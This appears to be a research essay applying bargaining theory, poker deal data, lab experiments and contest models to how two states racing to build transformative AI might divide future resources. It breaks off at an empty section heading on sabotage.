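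This result depends on several assumptions, including that the loser of the race keeps almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers. Suppose the winner would get 9,000 units and the loser 1,000. Nash's rule would then give the trailing party 19.5% when its chance of winning is 10%, and 11.1% when its chance is 1%. As its chance approached zero, its share would approach 10%, which is what it would keep after losing.

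Another assumption is that the leader always wants more. If extra resources stopped mattering to it beyond 1,000 units, it would never need more than 1,000 to give up racing. The trailing party could then get up to 90%, even with almost no chance of winning. Mohseni calls a related assumption the premise of insatiable goals. In that model, an AI system that can do without humans and has nothing to fear from them leaves them as well off as before only if it cares about them. If its goals are insatiable, it has to care more about them as it becomes more capable. Forethought's model also assumes that each country cares only about its own resources. A leader that placed some value on the other country's welfare might give up part of its winnings voluntarily.

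The figures also assume that the two sides have equal bargaining power. Mohseni uses a weighted version of Nash's rule, in which one side can have more power because it is more patient, acts faster or can commit itself to a position. If the leader in Forethought's model has a 90% chance of winning, giving it nine times the trailing party's weight raises its share from 88.5% to 97.8%. If the leader could make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it could offer just over 2.5 units and keep more than 99.9%, even though the trailing party has a 10% chance of winning.

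Finally, Forethought's model leaves out the cost of racing, sabotage of the leader's work, and the risk of a catastrophe that ruins both countries. Including any of these would make racing less attractive to the leader and so raise the largest share the trailing party could get.

### Poker players who split the prize

Poker players near the end of a tournament also decide whether to exchange a chance of winning for a guaranteed share. *Initiating Bargaining* (Goldreich and Pomorski, 2009) uses data on 1,246 online tournaments from April to July 2007. Players start with equal numbers of chips and drop out when they have lost them all. Once nine or fewer remain, any of them can propose that they stop competing for the remaining prize money and divide it. The game continues unless every remaining player agrees. First prize averaged $17,628 and second prize $10,273.

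To estimate what players could expect from playing on, Goldreich and Pomorski treated each chip as a lottery ticket for first prize. A player with 60% of the chips then has a 60% chance of winning. This model ignores skill, but it fitted the results of tournaments that ended without a deal.

Players struck deals in 31% of the tournaments and negotiated without success in another 34%. In the completed deals, expected winnings explained about 89% of the variation in what players received. This is good evidence that people turn odds into shares when they agree, but the 89% figure excludes the negotiations that failed.

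Custom explains part of the fit. About a third of the deals were equal splits. In another third, each player first received the lowest remaining prize, and the players then divided the rest in proportion to their chips. With two players left, this second method gives each of them exactly their expected winnings. So the players may have followed a familiar formula and bargained little over how much each feared the gamble.

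In deals between two players, the weaker one got more than their expected winnings. Each extra dollar of expected winnings added about 83 cents to a player's share of the deal. If two players were competing for the average prizes, one with 75% of the chips and one with 25%, the weaker player could expect $12,112 from playing on, and the estimate implies a deal worth about $12,430. Nash's rule with logarithmic utility predicts only about $16 more than expected winnings, so risk aversion doesn't explain most of this premium. The stronger player may have found it easier to agree to something nearer an even split. Goldreich and Pomorski compare this to experiments in which people who could keep nearly everything give some of it away.

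The pattern changed when three or more players made a deal. Those with the most chips and those with the fewest both gained at the expense of those in the middle. Goldreich and Pomorski suggest that players with few chips may lose little by holding up a deal until the others pay them more. If the same happened in a race between several states, a middling competitor could get a smaller share than its chance of winning. A model with only a leader and a trailing party cannot show this.

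### Why unequal players agreed less often

Deals were more likely when players had similar numbers of chips. In theory this shouldn't matter much, since players could agree on payments that matched their positions. Goldreich and Pomorski checked whether near-equal players agreed more often because an equal split was an obvious choice, but the pattern remained when they left out equal splits. It also remained when they accounted for how much risk a deal would remove.

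They favour an explanation based on private information. Each player knows more about their own skill and appetite for risk than the others do. A strong player can therefore demand more than their chips seem to justify, and the others can't tell whether the demand is reasonable. When the stakes are very unequal, the weaker players may be unable to give up enough to make honesty worthwhile for the stronger one.

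The behaviour of successful players fits this account. Agreement was about 16 percentage points less likely when one of the last two players ranked among the site's top 200. Highly ranked players rejected more proposals but received somewhat more in the deals they made. A laboratory with a strong unreleased model is in a similar position. It may be right to demand more than its public results justify, but be unable to prove this without revealing what it has.

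Weaker players usually opened the negotiations, and stronger ones were more likely to veto them. Opening the talks had little effect on a player's payment in the deals that followed, lowering it by an estimated average of about $14. This is mildly encouraging for a trailing state that worries about looking weak, although poker players can already see from the chips who is behind.

### From poker to states

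The poker players could count each other's chips, and the site paused the game while they talked. Its staff then paid out the agreed amounts, so a player who later won all the chips could not take back the money. States racing to build transformative AI would have to estimate each other's odds from incomplete evidence and find their own way to make an agreement hold.

Another difference is that a state might be able to impose a settlement by force, whereas a poker player who dislikes the offers can only keep playing. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, Powell (1996) studied bargainers who can use legal, military or political power to impose a settlement, at some loss to themselves. If a state has this option, the offers it will accept also depend on what it could gain by force.

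The money at stake gave poker players much less reason to settle than the states in Forethought's model would have. A player who lost the final contest still won second prize, and the average second prize was more than half the average first prize. With logarithmic utility and even odds, splitting the top two prizes equally was worth about $493 more to each player than the gamble, a gain of less than 4%. In Forethought's model, an equal split gives each country 50 times its certainty equivalent. Tournament players also presumably enjoy gambling more than most people, and many may have wanted to keep playing. If states fear losing as much as Forethought assumes, they could therefore be more willing to make a deal than these players were.

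But the study provides little evidence about very lopsided races, such as one in which the leader has a 90% chance of winning, because most of its contests were far more even. Goldreich and Pomorski measured inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same number of chips, to 1, where one player has them all. The average was 0.20 in negotiations that led to a deal and 0.30 in those that failed. With two players, 0.20 means a 60–40 split of the chips, and 0.30 means 65–35.

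## Is the race an alternative to the talks or what happens while they last?

The site that ran the poker tournaments paused the game while players discussed a deal. Two states negotiating over transformative AI might keep racing during the talks, or they might hold back, with each side free to leave at any time and make an all-out bid for dominance. The leader could have a 90% chance of winning in both cases, yet bargaining theory predicts very different deals. Nash's solution alone can't explain the difference, because it takes the disagreement point as given and leaves out offers, refusals and the passing of time.

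### Taking turns to make offers

Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, put these back in. Two parties divide a pie, here 100 units. The first proposes a division. The second either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes its own proposal one round later. They take turns with no limit on the number of rounds, and both get nothing if they never agree. Both are impatient, and δ is again the discount factor, this time for a delay of one round.

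Suppose δ is 0.9, and call the amount the proposer can expect to keep x. The other party can always refuse and become the proposer next round. It would then keep x, but a round later, which is worth 0.9x to it now. The first proposer therefore has to offer 0.9x and has no reason to offer more. It keeps 100 − 0.9x, and since this must equal x, x is 52.6. The other party accepts the remaining 47.4 immediately. In general, the first proposer's share of the pie is

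1 / (1 + δ)

*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein 1989), a survey of the field, proves that stubbornness or bluffing can't support other deals if the parties carry out a threat only when doing so is in their interest at the time. Let M be the largest share a proposer could get in any equilibrium that meets this condition, and m the smallest. A party that refuses an offer can't get more than δM, so the proposer can always keep at least 1 − δM. The refusing party can also be sure of at least δm, so the proposer can never keep more than 1 − δm. The gap between M and m is therefore at most δ times itself, so it must be zero.

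Going first is worth less as the offers become more rapid. When δ is 0.999, the first proposer gets 50.03 units, and in the limit the parties split the pie equally. If they differ in patience, the first proposer's share is

(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

and as offers become rapid this approaches r2 / (r1 + r2), where r1 and r2 are the rates at which the two parties discount the future. A party that discounts by 5% a year gets two thirds of the pie from a party that discounts by 10%, whoever speaks first.

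The division depends heavily on the form that losses from delay take. If each party instead loses a fixed amount for every round without a deal, and the first proposer loses less per round than the other party, the first proposer gets the entire pie, however small the difference. If it loses more, it gets only the amount the other party loses in one round.

### Which payoffs belong in Nash's formula

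*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) uses two versions of this game to work out what the disagreement point should be. In one, the parties want to settle because they are impatient. In the other, they don't mind waiting, but each refusal carries some chance that an outside event ends the talks for good. Both versions lead to Nash's solution as the time between offers in the first, or the chance of a breakdown in the second, becomes very small.

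The disagreement points differ, though. If the parties agree because they are impatient, the formula should use the payoffs they receive while they disagree. If they agree because the talks might break down, it should use what they would receive after a breakdown. The 1989 survey gives the example of a union and a firm bargaining over wages during a strike, where the disagreement point is what workers and owners receive each week while the strike lasts.

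Real talks can involve both pressures. If a breakdown would give a party b, breakdowns arrive at a rate of λ per year, and the party discounts the future at a rate of r, then its disagreement payoff is

λb / (λ + r)

This is the breakdown payoff, discounted for the time the party expects to wait for it. It is close to b if breakdowns are frequent and close to zero, the model's value for an endless impasse, if they are rare.

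### Walking away with 90, or with 40

Neither version lets a party leave by choice. Suppose the parties are equally patient and receive nothing while they talk, but the leader can quit whenever it has just refused an offer and take a fixed amount elsewhere, its outside option. The trailing party has no such option. One common method uses the value of the leader's option as its disagreement payoff in Nash's formula and splits the rest equally. The game with alternating offers leads instead to the outside option principle, under which the option has no effect unless it is worth more than the leader would get without it. If it is, the leader gets exactly what the option is worth.

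| Leader can walk away with | Splitting the difference | Outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 95 and 5 | 90 and 10 |
| 40 | 70 and 30 | 50 and 50 |

The leader can't credibly threaten to quit the talks if quitting is worth less to it than the deal. If quitting is worth 40, the leader might still demand 70 and threaten to quit. But the trailing party can refuse and offer 50, knowing that the leader will stay because 50 is more than 40.

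With an option worth 90, however, the leader would quit if the trailing party offered 50. The leader still can't get 95, because the trailing party can refuse that demand and offer a little over 90, and the leader would then get less by quitting. The trailing party only has to match the option, so it keeps all of the surplus.

*On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* argues that legal scholars often split the difference where they shouldn't. An alternative that benefits a party only after it leaves the talks can't make holding out easier for that party.

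The principle depends on when a party can leave. In the version above, a party can leave only after rejecting an offer, so its opponent always has a last chance to keep it in the talks. If a party can instead leave right after its opponent rejects its offer, it can present that offer as final. The 1989 survey reports that there are then several equilibria, and the threat to leave works in some of them. *Randomly Available Outside Options in Bargaining* finds a range of possible deals, some of them delayed, when parties can leave only at random moments and their outside options are of middling value.

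The outside option may also be a deal with someone else. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. If one buyer values the good at 100 and the other at 60, the outside option principle predicts a price of 60, but they show that any price from 50 to 100 can be an equilibrium. A leading state that could ally with a third country instead of with its main rival would be in a similar position.

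### What people do in the laboratory

The two rules are fairly easy to distinguish by experiment, since an outside option worth 40% of the money should add 20 percentage points to its owner's share under splitting the difference and nothing under the outside option principle. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) had people bargain by alternating offers and compared the results with both predictions. The outside option principle did well compared with splitting the difference.

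Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, got less encouraging results. They varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance that bargaining would be cut off and who moved first, in all combinations. The results largely contradicted game theory's predictions, and the players often wasted part of what they could have shared. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Still, behaviour tended to differ more between conditions where the theory predicted larger differences.

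Most real negotiations have no fixed order of offers. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) had 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all students, play chicken farmers. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could chat and exchange proposals freely. The farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how heavily eggs were taxed and how many hens each farmer would get without a deal.

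The most frequent agreement gave both farmers equal earnings. On average, the results were closest to a rule that experimenters call "deal me out". It divides the earnings equally unless this would leave someone with less than their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly their fallback. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions fit the results poorly.

When equally patient parties divide 100 units, deal-me-out gives the same shares as the outside option principle. But the farmers may not have been reasoning about credible threats. They had a deadline, after which they got their fallbacks whether or not they wanted to leave, and such fallbacks would normally belong in Nash's formula. A simpler explanation is that people like equal splits and depart from them only when an equal split would leave somebody with less than their fallback. This preference could also explain some of the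 outside option principle's success in the 1989 experiment.

Some of the farmers gave up as much as 44% of their fallback for an equal division, but they rarely did so when it would have cost them 62% or more. A leader with a fallback of 90 would also give up 44% by accepting 50, so if the result applied directly, an even split would be just barely acceptable. Relying on this would be a mistake, since the participants in Paris earned less than a euro a round on average.

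Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, studied bargaining in which one side's fallback could be worth more than half of the total being divided. Participants earned their fallbacks by doing a repetitive task. In theory, an extra unit of fallback should raise a person's share of the deal by half a unit and lower the other person's by the same amount. Actual shares usually changed less than this. They came close to the prediction only when participants could negotiate freely and one of them had a fallback above half, so that an even split would have paid that person less than the fallback. This case is the most like a race with a strong leader, and it suggests that the habit of splitting equally would give the trailing party little protection in such a race.

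People can still be drawn to an equal split when one of them has a much better fallback, if they have to face each other. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment in which one person's fallback was about 80% of the money being divided. Many pairs still split the money equally, but they bargained in person and had to sign a joint record of their agreement.

Very unequal fallbacks also make agreement harder. Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (*Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining*, 2017) studied a game in which one person makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. Both sides demanded more as their own fallbacks improved, and rejections became more likely when the fallbacks were far apart. People appealed to whichever idea of fairness favoured them. The poker players also agreed less often when their positions were unequal.

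### A race that continues during the talks

If two countries keep racing while they negotiate, there is some chance each month that one of them wins the race. If one does, the talks break down because the winner no longer needs a deal. The 1986 result implies that the value of racing then belongs in Nash's formula, as in the earlier calculations with Forethought's model.

The pace of the race can also matter, because the leader's threat to race is weaker when victory is further off. Suppose the winner gets all 100 units, the leader has a 90% chance of winning, and both countries are indifferent to risk and discount the future by 5% a year. If the race lasts two years on average, the disagreement payoffs are about 82 and 9, and the deal is 86 to 14. If it lasts 20 years on average, the payoffs are 45 and 5, and the deal is 70 to 30.

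This holds only if a deal would let the countries enjoy the 100 units sooner. Nobody can use the resources of other stars until the necessary technology exists, and a treaty may not bring that date forward. If it doesn't, the discounting affects the deal and the race equally, and the shares return to 90 and 10.

The countries can also change how hard they race from month to month. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) adds such choices to Rubinstein's game. In each round without agreement, the parties play another game that determines their payoffs for that round. The negotiation can then have many equilibria, so the theory may no longer predict a single deal.

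### A bid for dominance after the talks

Now suppose that both countries stop racing while they talk, and that either can leave for good to make an all-out bid for dominance, which makes the bid an outside option. In Forethought's model, each country starts with 10 units, so they are in the same position during the pause. If they are also equally patient, the talks alone would lead them to split the 10,000 units evenly. A leader with a 90% chance of winning values its bid at 3,981 units, less than the 5,000 it would get from an even split, so its threat to leave is not credible.

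The trailing party's share under the two arrangements is as follows:

| Leader's chance of winning | Race continues during the talks | Race begins only if someone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 11.5% | 50% |
| 95% | 6.2% | 36.9% |
| 99% | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

At 90%, pausing the race during the talks helps the trailing party more than switching to any other bargaining solution considered so far. The size of the effect depends on how much both countries fear losing. If they were indifferent to risk and racing cost nothing, there would be almost no surplus to bargain over, and the trailing party would get about 10% whether or not the race paused.

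A trailing state therefore has a strong reason to ask for a pause before the talks begin, and the leader has an equally strong reason to refuse. A pause needs the leader's consent. If the leader expects 88.5% from talking while it races and 50% from talking during a pause, it will keep racing unless the trailing state offers it something in return. And if one side secretly ignored the pause, the race would again continue during the talks.

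A bid for dominance counts as an outside option only if it ends the talks. If a government can announce a crash programme, see how its rival reacts and return to the table a month later, the programme is part of what happens during the talks. Negotiators can also race during the talks while having the option to leave them for an all-out bid. Suppose that ordinary racing during the talks is worth 60 units to the leader and 10 to the trailing party, so that Nash's rule gives them 75 and 25. If an all-out bid is worth 70 to the leader, the split doesn't change. If it is worth 85, the trailing party has to concede 85 and keeps 15.

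Once the leader is nearly certain to win, the trailing party gets very little under either rule. If the leader could walk away with 99 of 100 units and the trailing party with nothing, splitting the difference would leave the trailing party half a unit. The outside option principle would leave it one unit, the most the leader would concede.

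## How much of the prize is used up in racing for a stronger position?

The calculations so far have treated each side's odds of winning as fixed. But a state or laboratory can improve its odds by buying more chips or hiring more researchers, and better odds usually bring a larger share of any deal. If its rivals do the same and all these efforts cancel out, every side ends up with its original odds and fewer resources.

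### The price of a better chance

A contest success function is a formula that turns each side's effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, describes the one named after the economist Gordon Tullock as the workhorse of research on conflict. If two sides spend x1 and x2, the first side's chance of winning is

x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m)

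The exponent m measures decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. When m is 1, the contest works like a raffle, so a side that puts in twice as much effort as its rival holds two thirds of the tickets and wins 67% of the time. When m is 4, the same side wins 94% of the time.

Suppose two equally capable rivals compete for 100 units, m is 1, and both are indifferent to risk. If one spends x and the other spends y, the first can expect to come out ahead by

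100x / (x + y) − x

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 100 units by spending x and y, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The first side gains from spending more as long as an extra unit adds more than one unit to its expected winnings, so it stops when 100y / (x + y)² = 1. The rival faces the same choice, so x and y both equal 25. Each side then wins half the time, as it would have if neither had spent anything, but together they have used up 50 of the 100 units. Economists call this loss rent dissipation.

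With n equal rivals, the fraction of the prize they use up is

m(n − 1) / n

Five rivals with m = 1 spend 16 units each, or 80 in total, and each expects a net gain of only 4 units. With two rivals, raising m from 1 to 2 doubles the loss from half the prize to all of it. If m is above 2, the formula no longer applies, because each side would lose on average and could do better by spending nothing.

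Rivals waste less when they are unequal. If each unit the leader spends does as much as nine units from the trailing party, both choose to spend 9, the leader wins 90% of the time, and only 18 units are used up. The trailing party gains just 1 unit on average, since it spends 9 for a 10% chance of winning 100.

### How a poorer side can catch up

In these examples, the prize comes from outside and nobody runs out of money. Countries, however, must divert resources to a race from other uses, and a richer country has more to divert. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that conflict often narrows the gap between rich and poor contenders even so, because the poorer ones have reason to fight harder. The richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough.

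Suppose two sides start with 90 and 10 units. Each can use a unit either to produce, which adds one unit to a common output, or to fight over that output. Tullock's formula then determines how much of the output each side gets.

Moving a unit from production to fighting makes the common output one unit smaller. A side that gets two thirds of the output bears two thirds of that loss, while a side that gets one third bears only one third. Fighting is therefore cheaper for the side with the smaller share. If m is 1, the poorer side would like to put more than 10 units into fighting, so it puts in everything it has. The richer side then chooses the amount F that maximises

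F / (F + 10) × (90 − F)

The best choice satisfies F² + 20F = 900, which makes F about 21.6. The richer side produces with its remaining 68.4 units, and the poorer side gets 10/31.6, or about 32%, of what it produces. The same calculation for higher values of m gives these results:

| m | Richer side's fighting | Output | Poorer side's share | Poorer side gets | Richer side gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
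| 1 | 21.6 | 68.4 | 31.6% | 21.6 | 46.8 |
| 2 | 22.4 | 67.6 | 16.6% | 11.2 | 56.4 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 69.2 | 10.0% | 6.9 | 62.3 |
| 4 | 19.2 | 70.8 | 6.8% | 4.8 | 66.0 |

The poorer side more than doubles what it began with at m = 1 but loses half of it at m = 4. Its share of the output equals its original 10% when m is about 3.

When the starting positions are less extreme, the poorer side catches up completely. If the sides start with 70 and 30 units and m is 1, each puts 25 into fighting and ends up with 25. The richer side loses its whole advantage, but the poorer side is also left with less than it started with.

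This depends on the richer side being unable to protect any of its output. If its farms and factories were safe from its rival, it would have less to lose, and the poorer side would have less to gain by fighting. The example fits AI best if the winner of the race could take everything the loser has.

### What is m for AI?

An observer can estimate how many chips two countries have and how much they spend, but converting those estimates into odds requires a value for m, which nobody has. When the leader makes twice the effort of the trailing party, Nash's rule, with the figures from Forethought's model, gives the trailing party about 34% of the resources if m is 1 and about 7% if m is 4. The uncertainty about m matters more than most choices between bargaining solutions.

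One argument for a high m is that AI may speed up AI research, so that a small early advantage compounds. *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project about how the world should handle superintelligence, seems at first to support a high m too. It doesn't predict much of a lead for the winner of a race, but it says that if the companies manage to align their AIs, a tiny group could still control the world's only superintelligences for some months and have options that amount to taking over the world.

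But a short lead with an enormous payoff is compatible with a low m. Decisiveness, m, measures how much effort determines who wins, and the winner may take everything even in a race decided by luck. If three laboratories finish within weeks of each other, a failed training run or one good idea could determine the order, even if one of them had spent twice as much as the others. The leading laboratories often change places and others copy them quickly, which fits a low m. Decisiveness may also be low now and rise once AI systems do most of the research.

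A low m is better for the trailing party in a lopsided race, and for everyone in a race between equals. If the two sides in Hirshleifer's kind of contest start with 50 units each, they put half of their resources into fighting when m is 1 and four fifths when m is 4, but they split the output equally in both cases.

### Contests in the laboratory

Yvonne Durham, Jack Hirshleifer and Vernon Smith tested the paradox of power in an experiment published in 1998 and returned to it in a handbook chapter, *The Paradox of Power*. Participants chose between contributing to a common pot and fighting over it, with conflict set at two levels of decisiveness. According to Clarke and Sopher's *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (2017), the results support the paradox, and participants fought more when conflict was more decisive. Participants couldn't negotiate, so the experiment tested the contest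 but not bargaining under the threat of one.

Clarke and Sopher added bargaining in an experiment where each pair of people had ten units between them, split either 5–5 or 7–3. Each person put some units into defence, and the rest went into a pie, along with one extra unit representing the gains from trade. Both then demanded a part of the pie. If the demands exceeded the pie, either person could concede. If neither did, a random draw gave one of them the whole pie, and putting more into defence raised a person's chance of winning.

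When the draw works like a raffle, two people who are indifferent to risk and expect a fight should each put three units into defence, even if they start with 7 and 3. This shrinks the pie from a possible 11 units to 5. Clarke and Sopher also used a formula in which the odds depend on the difference between the two amounts instead of their ratio. A lead of one unit then gives a 73% chance of winning, whether the amounts are 2 and 1 or 101 and 100. In a raffle, a lead of 101 to 100 would barely improve the odds. It isn't obvious which formula is closer to an AI race.

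Most participants spent more on defence than the theory predicts for people indifferent to risk. But they also compromised more often than predicted, even when fighting would have earned them more on average. Clarke and Sopher found signs that both risk aversion and generosity contributed to this.

Their paper cites a 2013 review by Roman Sheremeta that found the same overspending consistently across thirty earlier contest experiments. In some of these, people spent so much that even the winners lost money. If states behave like people in a laboratory, the formulas may understate how much they would spend on position, and the bargaining theory may overstate how often they would fight. The stakes in these games were small, so we don't know how large either error would be in a race between states.

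Building up a fallback can also reduce goodwill. In *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior* (Morita and Servátka, 2018), a buyer and a seller had 100 units to divide. The seller could first pay 10 units for an outside option worth 25, 35 or 65, and the buyer then made one offer. The option added nothing to the 100 units, but in theory a selfish buyer would offer the seller just enough to match it, or nothing if the seller had no option.

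Buyers offered more than the option was worth, but this premium shrank as the option's value rose. To check whether buyers were punishing sellers for buying the option, Morita and Servátka compared sellers who chose it with sellers who received it from a computer at random. Buyers seem to have resented the purchase only when the option was worth 65. They also made better offers to sellers who had passed up an option worth 65 than to sellers who had passed up a smaller one. A trailing state that visibly does not race might therefore get a somewhat better offer, if the leader is at all generous to begin with.

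### What a peaceful settlement saves

Skaperdas explains why rivals who expect to settle usually still make costly preparations to fight. The two sides choose how much to arm before they bargain, and no court can hold them to a promise to arm less. By the time they negotiate, the money is spent, and the strength it bought determines what each can demand.

Suppose a war would destroy 40% of a prize of 100 units, m is 1, and the sides are equal and indifferent to risk. If both expect to fight, they compete for the remaining 60 units. Each spends 15 on arms, wins half the time and ends up with 15 on average. If they expect to settle by Nash's rule instead, each gets 50 units but still spends 15 on arms, because arms improve a side's fallback by as much as they would improve its prospects in a war. Settling saves the 40 units that war would have destroyed, but the two sides still spend 30 on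 arms.

They would arm even more if they expected to divide the prize according to their odds of winning. Each would spend 25 units, because they would be competing for shares of all 100 units rather than the 60 that survive a war. Both would still be better off than if they fought, with 25 units each instead of 15.

Skaperdas treats these cases as members of one family of rules. Each side's share is

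w × (its chance of winning) + (1 − w) × 1/2

where w is the weight the rule gives to power. In this example each side spends 25w. If w is zero, the sides split the prize equally however strong they are, and neither has any reason to arm.

For AI, this means that a treaty can save only what the parties have not yet spent. The surplus from an agreement includes the cost of racing for another five years, if the agreement prevents that race, but not the cost of existing data centres. Those data centres still affect the odds, and so the terms.

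### Rules that give less reason to arm

In ordinary bargaining theory, no efficient rule is better than another for both parties, because what one gains the other loses. But one rule can be better for both when the choice of rule affects how much they arm. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) considers two sides that claim the same land. Each divides its labour between guns and production, and guns raise its chance of winning a fight for all of the land. Because extra land is worth less the more a side has, both prefer a division to a fight.

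Anbarci and colleagues compare three rules for this division. Splitting the surplus gives both sides the same gain over what they would expect from fighting. Under equal sacrifice, both sides give up the same amount, measured from the most each could get if its rival received only the minimum it would accept. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution lies between these two. When the two sides are identical, both do best under equal sacrifice and worst when they split the surplus.

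How a gun helps its owner depends on the rule for dividing what the two sides produce. When the sides split the surplus, a gun raises its owner's claim directly, and both sides share the loss from having less to divide. Under equal sacrifice, a gun lowers the most its owner could hope for, because the owner has less labour left for production. It helps the owner only indirectly, by lowering the most the rival could hope for.

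These rules can also be applied to Forethought's model, where equal gains in utility mean both countries multiply their minimum by the same factor, and equal sacrifices mean both get the same fraction of their maximum.

| Rule | Leader's share at a 90% chance of winning | Gain in share from raising one's chance from 50% to 51% |
|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 99.9% | 4.6 points |
| Nash | 88.5% | 0.9 points |
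| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 84.9% | 0.7 points |
| Equal sacrifice | 62.4% | 0.05 points |

If one of two evenly matched countries raises its chance of winning to 51%, its minimum rises from 100 units to about 110 and its rival's falls to about 91. A rule that divides everything in proportion to these minimums raises the country's share from 50% to about 55%. But the most it could hope for rises only from 9,900 units to 9,909, so a rule of equal sacrifice gives it almost no gain.

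Equal sacrifice and splitting the surplus both require comparing one party's utility with the other's, which Nash's rule avoids. That comparison makes sense if utility means tonnes of grain, but it is harder to defend if utility means how much two governments value galaxies. Anbarci and colleagues left Nash's rule out of their main analysis because it was difficult to compare mathematically, but in their simulations it behaved much like the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, as it does in the table.

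The outcome between unequal sides is less clear. Equal sacrifice is still the best rule for both if they are similar enough or the stakes are high enough, but no rule is best for both if they are very different or the stakes are low. A race for AI could combine very different sides with very high stakes. In Forethought's model, a leader with a 90% chance of winning would still prefer 62% of the resources to racing, but would have an obvious reason to argue for Nash's rule.

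*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, a later analysis that adds trade between the two sides, reaches the related conclusion that they arm more when the rule is more sensitive to what each could get by war. It also finds that Nash's rule always leads to some arming, but that equal sacrifice or splitting the surplus can support peace without arms if the gains from trade are large.

Anbarci and colleagues suggest that public disapproval of threats may give states a weak version of such a rule. They quote Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, which renounces war and armed forces. Japan has had "self-defence" forces since the 1950s, and few Japanese would support giving them up, but there has been some domestic resistance to building a military in proportion to the country's economy. On this view, a norm against threats can save resources even if everyone who supports it stays armed.

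### The warning in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 in its scenario. A supplement to the scenario, on how to govern space, warns that if people expect bargaining power to determine who gets what, they will spend the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, competing for stronger positions instead of cooperating to reduce risk. The contest models would predict this, with w close to 1.

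One idea in the supplement is to hand out the resources of space in stages, such as 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Two equal rivals in Tullock's contest with m = 1 together spend half the value of the prize, so they would spend 5 units competing for the first 10 instead of 50 competing for all 100. But this works only if winning the first round doesn't help a party win later ones. If it does, the parties are competing for everything at the start and will spend accordingly.

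Critics think other parts of the plan encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. In the scenario's epilogue, people can trade claims on space for assets on Earth, so those who were rich before AI arrived end up with a permanently larger share of the cosmos. Anyone who expects this has a reason to get rich quickly and to oppose safety measures that would delay their gains. One suggested remedy is to ban the sale of such claims. The epilogue also reserves 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. This rewards something better than accumulating wealth, but people would presumably put a lot of effort into looking altruistic.

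*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points to a similar problem among states. Under the plan it critiques, a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" decides which ways of training AI are too unsafe to allow. The paper objects that real agreements are supposed to limit the use of brute force, and that nations would hesitate to sign one that only informs how force is used. Weighting votes by clout would also give every signatory a reason to build up its own.

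### How much of the spending is wasted?

In contest models, the effort put into winning is a pure loss. That is roughly right for guns and lobbyists, but a data centre that improves a country's odds can also run AI models for hospitals and businesses. Some spending on AI would also happen without a race because it is profitable. Total spending on AI therefore overstates the waste.

Useful by-products may not reduce the waste from a race. Suppose half of every unit spent comes back to the party that spent it. Two equal rivals competing for 100 units would then each spend 50 instead of 25, because they lose only half of what they spend. Each would get 25 back and lose 25, the same as without the by-products. The waste falls if the benefits go to other people. If each rival spends 25 and half of that benefits the public, the combined net loss is 25 units instead of 50.

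Investments in a stronger position differ greatly in how much else they produce. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate the costs involved in keeping rivals out of space. A first mover could fill the best orbits with data centres, which would be useful in themselves. This might add $49 billion to $73 billion, or about 5–7%, to the cost of a rival's trillion-dollar presence in space. It could instead spend roughly $150 billion to $390 billion on interceptors to destroy rockets as they launch. Apart from their possible use in missile defence, the interceptors would produce little except a stronger position.

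The formulas also fit less well when the prize is this large. If Forethought's two countries were indifferent to risk and could borrow without limit, each would spend 2,500 units racing for a prize of 10,000. But each can spend at most the 10 units it starts with. Their combined 20 units represent everything people have today, but only 0.2% of the prize. Spending on chips and power stations therefore can't use up much of the long-term future, however badly the race goes. Only a loss that grows with the prize could, such as a catastrophe after laboratories cut corners on safety.

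A race through space would be another loss of this kind, because the competitors would be using up the prize itself. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes a free-for-all in which everyone tries to claim distant resources first, using up resources to push more and more probes closer to the speed of light. It proposes that each probe carry an AI system that enforces rules against such racing. It is unclear how much a free-for-all would waste, because nobody knows whether a civilisation could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to launch probes.

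## What does a trailing state gain from the ability to sabotage?

A state that expects to lose can spend more to improve its own odds, but it can also worsen the leader's prospects by sabotaging the leader's work. It then has spoiler capacity, which means it can reduce what the likely winner gets even though it can't win itself. If the leader would make concessions to avoid the damage, the trailing state can gain from this ability without using it.

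### When the parties choose the disagreement point

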